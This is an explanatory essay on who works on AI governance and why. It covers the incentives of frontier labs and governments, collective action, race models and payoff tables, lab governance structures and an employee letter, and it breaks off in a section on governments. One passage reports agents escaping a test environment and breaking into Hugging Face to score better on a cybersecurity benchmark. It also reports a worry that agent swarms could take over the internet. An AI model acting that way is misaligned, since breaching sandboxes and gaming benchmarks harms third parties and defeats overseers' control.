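# Who works on AI governance and why: the incentives of governments, frontier labs, philanthropies and think tanks

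## Who works on AI governance and how to compare their incentives

AI governance means the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and also the work of improving them. Besides government action, it includes companies' rules about when to release a new model, technical standards, and court decisions about who pays when a self-driving car hits someone. Governments, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and think tanks and nonprofits, many of which rely on philanthropic money, do most of the work. These groups stand to gain and lose quite different things from AI governance, and much of the argument in the field is about whose motives to trust.

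In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook on the subject, the political scientist Allan Dafoe separates two senses of the term. The descriptive sense refers to whatever policies, norms, laws and institutions shape AI, while the normative sense refers to the hope that these lead to good decisions, meaning effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive ones. A lobbyist trying to defeat a safety bill is doing AI governance in the descriptive sense. She will probably claim the normative sense too, as nearly everyone does, so the descriptive sense is the better guide to who takes part. Some definitions include the good purpose. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, for example, defines its field as studying and shaping governance systems in ways that help the world choose what role advanced AI will have. Read strictly, this definition excludes anyone who does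 the work for private advantage.

### The main groups

Among governments, the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Britain has the AI Security Institute and the European Union has its AI Office. Some of these bodies are more securely established than others. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June 2026 on a draft bill in Congress that would formally authorise CAISI and give it $100m a year. Different parts of the same country's government also act separately. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, a new federal Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risk, while eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

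The central companies are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. They write safety rules for themselves and try to influence the rules that governments write. Larger technology firms do the same on a bigger scale.

Think tanks do policy research to influence decisions. GovAI (2026), which began at Yale in 2016 and calls itself one of the first AI policy think tanks, announced in November 2026 that it hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. Think tanks don't all take the same position. For example, the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) argues against the slowdown that many people worried about AI want.

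Universities, trade unions, investors and rights groups also work on AI governance. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired 42 lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, nearly as many as Google's 45, according to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report from the campaign group Public Citizen. People and money also move between these groups. In *The Flood*, an essay of July 2026, Leicht finds only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington and expects their next large donors to be frontier lab employees who become rich when their companies go public.

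### How many people

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI governance, and the available estimates measure different things. A researcher who surveyed the field in 2022 guessed that around 60 people were working on AI governance out of concern for its very long-run effects. McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated about 500 full-time equivalents in non-technical AI safety work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 100 in 2022. The 2022 guess was based on people's motives and McAleese's estimate on their employers, so the two can't be compared to calculate a growth rate.

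McAleese's figure is rough too. He listed organisations, looked at their websites and estimated how many staff at each worked on the subject. He estimated 50 at the European AI Office and 40 at GovAI. A reader from a Cambridge research centre, for which he had estimated 25, replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Other readers thought the total was too low, because many people do such work at places that don't call it AI safety. The figure supports little more precise than "several hundred".

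Lobbyists are easier to count because US law requires them to file disclosures. Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 federal lobbyists reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Most of them also work on many other issues, so this figure isn't directly comparable with McAleese's 500. If they spent an average of a tenth of their time on AI (an illustrative share), their work would amount to about 360 full-time jobs, which is still a lot for one city.

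The closest available figure for the labs counts people who work on making models safe, so it is of little use for estimating how many work on policy. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson published an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Her Bloomberg column, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, used a count by the research firm Glass.ai, which had searched LinkedIn profiles and other public pages. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but supplied no figures of their own.

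### Four ideas from economics and politics

An *externality* is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who decides. Dafoe's AI example is the self-driving car. The manufacturer has its own reasons to care about buyers, but the driving software also affects everyone else on the road, who never chose the car. For any governance problem, he suggests asking which externalities it involves, how far they spread, and whether an existing institution has the reach to deal with them. A traffic safety agency more or less has that reach for cars. A model that people use in a hundred countries is harder to govern, because no national regulator has authority everywhere it might do damage.

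Such costs needn't be any one person's fault. In an earlier essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research centre at Oxford, Dafoe gave the example of the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl and climate change, though no one person's negligence or malice explains them. He calls such dangers structural risks.

A *public good* is a benefit that no one can be excluded from, so each beneficiary is tempted to let others pay. National defence is a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. A lower chance of an AI disaster is also a public good, because if one government pays for research that makes powerful models safer, people in countries that paid nothing are safer too. The encyclopedia's article *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where people must contribute resources from cases where they must restrain themselves, as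 with pollution. AI governance involves both, since someone has to fund safety research and someone may have to hold back a profitable release.

The economist Mancur Olson applied this reasoning to politics. He argued that groups with a common interest may not act on it, although people had generally assumed they would, much as individuals act on theirs. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary entry that restates the argument of his 1965 book, gives the example of a farmer who would profit from a tariff on imports of his crop. The farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for the tariff, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether it is adopted. So he keeps his money, and if every farmer reasons this way, there is no lobby.

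Whether a group organises depends on its size. When an industry has two equal firms, each gets half of whatever its lobbying wins, which may be reason enough to lobby alone. Each also notices what the other does, so they can bargain. In a group of a million, each member gets a millionth, and no member's contribution makes a visible difference to anyone else. Olson calls groups of that size "latent". They organise only with what he calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. A union may make membership a condition of the job, and a medical association may offer its members referrals and insurance. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly lack such incentives and are mostly unorganised. The usual shorthand for this contrast between small and large groups is concentrated versus diffuse interests.

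Public support for AI safety rules in the US is broad but not very deep. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode from after the November 2026 US elections, cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development. He describes policy as massively out of line with what voters say they want. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes the pollster David Shor as ranking AI 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, even after a sharp rise. In the lobbying data, companies and their trade groups account for 82% of lobbyist-client pairings, while unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients account for 18%.

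Public Citizen's data behind that 82% show who hired lobbyists, but not what the lobbyists asked for or whether they got it. The more than one thousand clients include hospitals, broadcasters, banks and weapons makers, which can't all want the same thing from AI policy. Public Citizen also campaigns for regulation and holds that corporate lobbying has stifled it.

The theory has long had critics. The political economist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis", and zero is plainly too low, since people do give money and time to causes that would continue without them. The sociologist Pamela Oliver makes a more specific objection in a paper on the paradox of group size. She argues that a larger group has more resources and more potential contributors, so a few members with enough money or conviction are sufficient.

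The US campaign of 2026 seems to fit Oliver's account fairly well. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates), started with more than $100m from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman to discourage AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin reported that by mid-October it had taken in no new donations for a quarter, and that committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of election money. A diffuse interest such as AI safety can evidently find backers. Olson's logic may still explain why it depends on a few large ones, since he also expected the member with the most at stake to pay while the rest benefit.

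*Regulatory capture* is a situation in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, for example when officials rely on the industry for information or hope for a job there. Tanglis and O'Grady describe conditions for it at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which has great influence over how data centres get their electricity. A former chairman's consulting firm now represents the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, in the rule-making process of a regional power market that the commission oversees. A former commissioner is a partner at another firm that promotes data centres. These ties show that former regulators now sell their expertise to one side, but not that the commission has ever changed a decision to favour the industry.

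### A rule for comparing stakes

These ideas can go into one piece of arithmetic. Take an actor that looks only to its own stake. It will pay for a safety measure if the cost is less than the fall in the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss that it would itself bear:

C < Δp × L

Here C is the cost of the measure, Δp the fall in probability and L the actor's own loss if the disaster happens. Suppose, as an illustration, that a $1bn measure cuts the chance of a $10tn global disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth 0.001 × $10tn, or $10bn, to the world, which is ten times its cost. It is worth less to any single actor who would bear only part of the loss.

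| Who decides | Own loss | Value of the measure to them | Pays $1bn? | Pays $5bn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world, acting as one | $10tn | $10bn | Yes | Yes |
| A country bearing a quarter of the loss | $2.5tn | $2.5bn | Yes | No |
| A country bearing 4% of the loss | $0.4tn | $0.4bn | No | No |
| A firm worth $0.4tn | at most $0.4tn | at most $0.4bn | No | No |

If the measure costs $1bn, the large country buys it out of self-interest and comes out $1.5bn ahead, while everyone else gets $7.5bn of protection for free. Olson called this pattern the exploitation of the great by the small. If the measure costs $5bn, the world still gets two dollars for every dollar spent, but no country in the table would buy it alone. Two countries that each bear a quarter of the loss would only break even if they split the bill. The purchase makes sense only for a group of countries that together bear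 more than half the loss, and they then have to agree on who pays what. Every measure priced between $2.5bn and $10bn is worth buying for the world but not for any single country, and much of the case for international agreements rests on such measures.

The measure is worth the same $0.4bn to the small country and the firm, but for different reasons. The country bears a fixed share of the damage, so if the disaster were ten times as large, the measure would be worth $4bn to it and it would be willing to pay the $1bn. The firm can't lose more than it has, so its figure stays at $0.4bn however bad the disaster gets, and the remaining damage is an externality in the strict sense. So the worse the disaster, the smaller the share of the damage that the firm's owners have a financial reason to prevent. A richer firm has more to lose, but even if the disaster would wipe it out, it would need to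 be worth more than $1tn for the $1bn measure to pay for itself.

The rule takes Δp as given, but people disagree enormously about it. The Center for Data Innovation article reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed with the warning and personally put the risk above 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a measure would remove a tenth of it has a Δp of one percentage point, ten times the figure in the table. On that belief the measure is worth up to $4bn to the firm, which would pay the $1bn out of self-interest alone. A sceptic whose Δp is a tenth of the table's figure wouldn't pay even on behalf of the whole world, because the benefit would only equal the price. Differences in belief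 can easily outweigh differences in stake, and an observer who sees a lab or a government refuse to pay can't tell from the refusal whether its beliefs or its stake explain it.

Rivalry changes both sides of the inequality. Dafoe describes great powers as being under anarchy, with no higher authority to enforce a bargain, and he expects a high-stakes race to push them to cut corners on safety. (Labs race each other as well.) Suppose the large country's rival carries on regardless, so that the measure removes only half as much risk. Its value to the large country drops from $2.5bn to $1.25bn. If the delay also gives the rival an advantage worth $0.5bn, the cost rises from $1bn to $1.5bn, and the measure is no longer worthwhile.

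Individuals make the decisions in countries and firms, and their own gains and losses can differ a lot from those of the organisation. A minister may leave office long before the disaster she could have prevented. Calculating Google's losses would not have predicted that Robert O'Callahan, an engineer whose post Mowshowitz quotes, would leave the company in the autumn of 2026. He left because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast.

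### Domestic and global impartiality

O'Callahan was presumably thinking about more than himself. But people who look beyond their own interest may differ in whose interests they consider, and two attitudes that are both called impartiality lead to different decisions. *Domestic impartiality* gives equal weight to all groups within one's own country, while *global impartiality* gives equal weight to all people, whatever their country.

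An official in the country that bears a quarter of the loss might be perfectly impartial at home, giving the lab's shareholders no more weight than nurses or farmers. She would approve the $1bn measure even if the firm objected, because the country as a whole gains $2.5bn. She would reject the $5bn version because three quarters of the benefit would go to foreigners. No interest group has captured her, and she has made no mistake by her own standard. A colleague with the same facts but a global standard would approve both.

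A country's decision to spend $1bn on AI safety is therefore no evidence that anyone there cares about the rest of the world. Spending $5bn might be evidence of that, but a higher estimate of the risk would explain it equally well.

The two attitudes can also lead to opposite conclusions. A policy might lower expected losses at home by $2bn but raise them abroad by $3bn, for instance by driving dangerous experiments into another country. The domestically impartial official would support it, while her globally impartial colleague would oppose it. Global impartiality doesn't always favour more caution, either. Dafoe reports that economists overwhelmingly expect AI to create benefits large enough to make everyone better off, and a person who weighs all people equally must also count the benefits they would lose from a delay. If the $1bn measure also delayed $12bn of benefits worldwide, the globally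 impartial official should reject it.

Some people who hold global impartiality also count future people, a view close to what philosophers call longtermism. For a disaster that ended humanity, L would then include everyone who might otherwise have lived, and almost any budget looks small by comparison. The decision then depends on Δp, the quantity in the rule that people know least about.

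## Why frontier labs work on governance

A firm that considers only its own finances will spend money to prevent losses up to the amount that would bankrupt it, but not to prevent harm beyond that. The people who run frontier labs say they do more than that, and in 2026 several of them asked governments to regulate their companies. They have both commercial and non-commercial reasons for working on governance, but competition works against nearly all of these reasons.

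### The labs' own case

Lab staff work with models that nobody outside has seen, so they can claim to know the dangers first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of this claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have learned little from the models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

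Labs don't always know their own systems best, though. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to do better on a cybersecurity benchmark. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the break-in and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

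An accident would also hurt the lab that caused it, and probably its rivals. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, makes the commercial argument in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that a technical lead will matter little if people and governments don't trust the technology enough to adopt it. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants every frontier company to act as if the July incident had happened to it.

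Customers and recruits may reward caution too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. Amodei doesn't say how many cases there were, so the size of the effect is unknown.

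The recruiting story is part of a larger theory that Amodei calls the "race to the top". A careful company at the frontier shows that it can be careful and still compete, publishes its safety methods, and so puts pressure on the others to match it. The best recent example is his September offer to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same, as the theory predicts. But the Hugging Face breach had already put OpenAI under pressure to accept more scrutiny, so OpenAI might have done so without Anthropic's offer.

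Amodei concedes that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but it also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one on safety and one on capabilities, and that this is a bad trade-off for anyone who thinks even the best current safety practice falls far short. How good the trade-off is depends on how much faster AI has advanced and how much more careful other labs have become because of Anthropic, and nobody has measured either.

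Setting an example has limits, and both companies now want rules that bind everyone. This is a large change for OpenAI, which warned California's governor that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). By June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework that would build on state safety laws. In September, Lehane called for mandatory national requirements and endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. He attributes OpenAI's change in position to the recent jump in capabilities.

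Amodei's September plan has three steps: the embedded evaluators, then common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. In November he added an outline for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human direction. He also wants to preserve the American lead and, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, to keep advanced chips out of China and protect models better against theft.

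Rules can keep smaller competitors out of a market, so outsiders are suspicious when companies ask for regulation. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, the state's AI safety law, and Fortune (2026) cited an expert who thought that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the aim. Lehane's proposal would exempt smaller competitors, since it covers only the handful of well-resourced labs that build the most capable systems. That partly answers the suspicion, though a lab just below the threshold would still face new costs as it grew.

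### Why ordinary incentives are weak

Companies in most industries have self-interested reasons to make safe products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sorts these reasons into market forces, liability law and regulation, and argues that all three are weaker for AI. Its authors all worked at OpenAI at the time.

Market forces encourage safety if buyers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one and pay less for the dangerous one, but buyers of AI systems mostly can't tell. Even developers struggle to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a lab may overestimate its own product's safety in good faith. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method when one failure may be irreversible. Many of the people at risk also aren't buyers. For example, a biased risk assessment tool purchased by a court can harm someone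 awaiting trial.

Liability is supposed to deal with harm to third parties by making the company pay. It works badly for diffuse harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, because no single company clearly caused them. It also works badly for harms so large that neither the company nor its insurer could cover the losses. Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to such extreme risks.

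Regulation can fill both gaps if regulators understand the technology, act fast enough and can prevent companies from moving elsewhere. There was hardly any regulation aimed at AI in 2019, but OpenAI alone now lists laws or bills in California, New York and Illinois that it has supported. Nolan reports that in 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. By her account, those decisions followed few rules and involved little transparency. A lab that can't predict what will get its model suspended has less reason to invest in any particular precaution.

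Drug companies race each other, as AI companies do, but they don't compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and markets, which together enforce a minimum standard of safety. On their account, AI companies are no worse than drug companies but are held to a lower minimum.

They make two assumptions that could be wrong. They assume that being first is an advantage, but research on other industries often finds that late entrants do better because they copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes. If that holds for AI, speed is worth less and there is less pressure to cut corners. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they don't believe but use as a worst case. They warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help to make them so.

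The sums involved make the worst case worth studying. Quartz noted that Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market's value is tied to AI.

### A model of the race

Fear of an accident isn't enough to make competitors careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a small mathematical model in which every team fears a disaster.

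Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The "enmity" e is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

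Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

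The safety level s is capped at 1, which means full safety, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. Adding teams raises that chance, because each team is less likely to be the one whose shortcut matters. More enmity also raises it. A larger µ lowers it, because skill then decides the race and skipping precautions gains little.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

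| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% |

The surprising result is that knowledge raises the risk. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is the gap to the second team divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, it accepts an 80% chance of disaster. Adding teams shrinks the typical gap. (There is an exception to the rule about numbers. If teams know only their own strength and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is then unlikely to win.)

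Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. With two teams and µ = 1, cutting enmity (e) to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50% to zero when neither team has any information, and from 67% to about 42% when both have full information.

Frontier labs are probably closest to the bottom row of the table, since they test each other's released models and compare scores on public benchmarks. The percentages don't carry over to the real world, because the model has one race with one winner and no customers, courts or regulators, and it leaves out everyone who isn't on a team. It does show that a lab can sincerely fear a disaster, count it as a total loss, and still cut its precautions because a rival is close.

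Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to general AI before OpenAI did. Acting on that commitment would reduce the number of competing teams, but so far it hasn't led OpenAI to join forces with Anthropic.

### Two labs and a choice

A smaller game shows what could change the outcome. Two labs each choose to be careful or fast. The payoffs are illustrative, with Lab A's listed first.

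| | Lab B careful | Lab B fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A careful | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Lab A fast | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma that Axios was referring to, Lab A does better by going fast whatever Lab B does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if Lab B is careful, and 3 instead of 1 if Lab B goes fast. Lab B reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 3, when they could have had 6 by both being careful.

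Now suppose that going fast alone yields only 5, perhaps because customers leave a reckless lab for its careful rival. Being careful together is now stable, because a lab that switches to going fast gets 5 instead of 6. Going fast together is also stable, because a lab that is careful alone still gets only 1. With two stable outcomes, each lab has to guess what the other will do.

Askell and colleagues give a formula for how confident it must be. Let p be Lab A's probability that Lab B will be careful. Lab A should be careful if

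6p + 1(1 − p) > 5p + 3(1 − p)

which holds when p is more than two thirds. Anything that softens the blow of being careful alone lowers the threshold. If the careful lab got 2 instead of 1, a probability just above one half would do.

The game also suggests why even a purely selfish lab might prefer a law to market pressure. Customers can punish a fast lab only if they can switch to a careful one, so they lower the payoff for going fast alone (8) but not the payoff when both labs go fast (3). A regulator could impose a fine of 3 on any lab that goes fast, whatever the other does, which would reduce those payoffs to 5 and 0. Each lab would then do better by being careful, whether or not it trusts the other to do the same. If both comply, neither pays the fine and each gets 6 instead of 3.

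Repetition also helps, because each lab can threaten to go back to racing if the other cheats. With the original payoffs, cheating gains 2 today and loses 3 in every later round, so cooperation holds if each lab gives each round at least 40% of the weight of the one before it. Labs also have to be able to detect cheating, which embedded evaluators would help them do by checking rivals' conduct. This doesn't conflict with the finding that knowledge is dangerous, because Armstrong and colleagues studied knowledge of rivals' strength. The threat loses its force, however, if a lab thinks the race is nearly over. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the game more like a single round, and many lab leaders now say that AI is speeding up its own development.

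An agreement between competing labs to slow down may break antitrust law, which is why Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The legal concern is reasonable, because a cartel would also want fewer releases and less competition. Askell and colleagues reply that labs can agree on a minimum of safety work and still compete on everything else. Their argument is right in principle, but it is harder to maintain once the agreement also limits how fast labs move.

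### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

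Anthropic's reasons match the game in the table, where a lab that holds back alone gets the 1 while its rival gets the 8, and no one is safer. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

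Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. In the same Time report, he warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm. Other objections concern the structure of the pledge. A pledge to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, and the new version lapses exactly then. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. And a rival that might have matched Anthropic's caution now has less reason to expect Anthropic to be cautious, which lowers the p that cooperation depends on.

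Under the new rule, Anthropic acts much like the leading team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which takes as much care as its lead allows. This could still be the right choice for Anthropic, because if the other labs were never going to reciprocate, keeping the old pledge would have meant a large sacrifice for little added safety. But the change means that the company most identified with the "race to the top" found competitive pressure too strong to keep its central promise.

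Labs may still pause without having promised to. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, though he calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. His September essay can be read as an attempt to restore what Anthropic gave up in version 3.0, but with the other labs bound too.

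### Who can overrule whom

Both companies have unusual legal structures meant to limit the influence of profit. Each is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This protects directors who choose safety over profit but does little to force that choice. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, so a member of the public harmed by a model can't sue the company for neglecting its public purpose. Even when shareholders do sue, a court will accept nearly any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

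The stronger restraints lie in who picks the directors.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the special power | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| What it can do | Appoint and remove the company's directors; halt a model's release through its safety committee | Elect a share of the directors that grows to a majority |
| Who can limit it | The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities | A large supermajority of shareholders, who can amend the trust without the trustees' consent |

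OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit arm under the nonprofit board's control. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Five days later Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were gone. Despite its full legal authority, the board couldn't run a company without staff or money.

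The present structure dates from a reorganisation in October 2025, which left the Foundation with about a quarter of the company's shares but control of its board. The two attorneys general obtained a condition that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. On paper this is stronger than the duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. A weakness is that nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the change, so if the Foundation's directors overruled the company's board, they would largely be overruling themselves.

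Anthropic's trustees hold no financial stake in the company. They have used their power to choose directors, including Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Overruling management would be a stronger step, and no public dispute has yet shown whether the trust could succeed. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the labs' safety policies, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless, since Anthropic hadn't published the size of the shareholder majority needed to change the trust's terms.

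Version 3.0 is the closest thing to a test. Under the earlier policy, changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed that the pledge should be dropped or the board went against their advice. Pressure from investors may also grow. Outlook India reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public share sale. Alberto, who chose to take the arguments in Amodei's September essay at face value, writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw the essay as marketing for that sale.

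### The companies and their staff

OpenAI's employees decided the outcome in 2023, and they had money at stake because a planned sale would have let them cash in shares at a valuation of about $86bn. In July 2026 lab employees acted together again, this time in favour of caution. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that more than 1,200 of them eventually signed, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason, as in the two-lab game, is that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

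The signatories include Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count from the day of publication that compares signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
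| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These are small minorities, though the staff totals include salespeople and others who may not have seen the text on its first day. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than average. Hardly anyone from xAI signed, as far as Mowshowitz could tell.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Axios reports Altman as saying that OpenAI helped to shape its language. The letter was therefore not a revolt against management, and statements like it are weak evidence that employees are more cautious than their employers.

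The signatories also disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks humanity has to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned response is better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the new instruments of government won't sprawl. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause but don't want one now.

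The wording was broad enough for all of them to sign, and some critics fault it for that. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objects to the opening line that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz thinks that a blunter text would have lost many of the signatories who made it important.

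Many lab employees hold equity, but signing the letter may not be a financial sacrifice. In the game, a coordinated slowdown raises each lab's payoff from 3 to 6, so a shareholder who cared only about that payoff could sign. Equity also gives employees a reason to oppose their lab slowing down alone, but the signatories aren't asking for that. Whether an employee signed is therefore weak evidence of how they weigh money against safety.

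A resignation is stronger evidence of sincere concern when it costs the person money. Jacob Coxon, who warned of extinction when he resigned from Anthropic, left before his equity had vested, according to NDTV.

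## Why governments work on AI governance

The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the US government because no lab could give them what they wanted, while a government can bind every company in its territory at once. Governments also have their own reasons to care how AI turns out, as well as reasons to hold back. In June 2026 the US government forced two of the world's most capable models off the market, but in September it settled for a voluntary agreement with the companies that build them.

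### The case for governments

In the two-lab game, a fine on reckless labs made caution the better choice whether or not the labs trusted each other. Only a government can impose such a fine or exempt rival labs from antitrust law so that they can agree to slow down. Governments can also act fast. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that on 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night.

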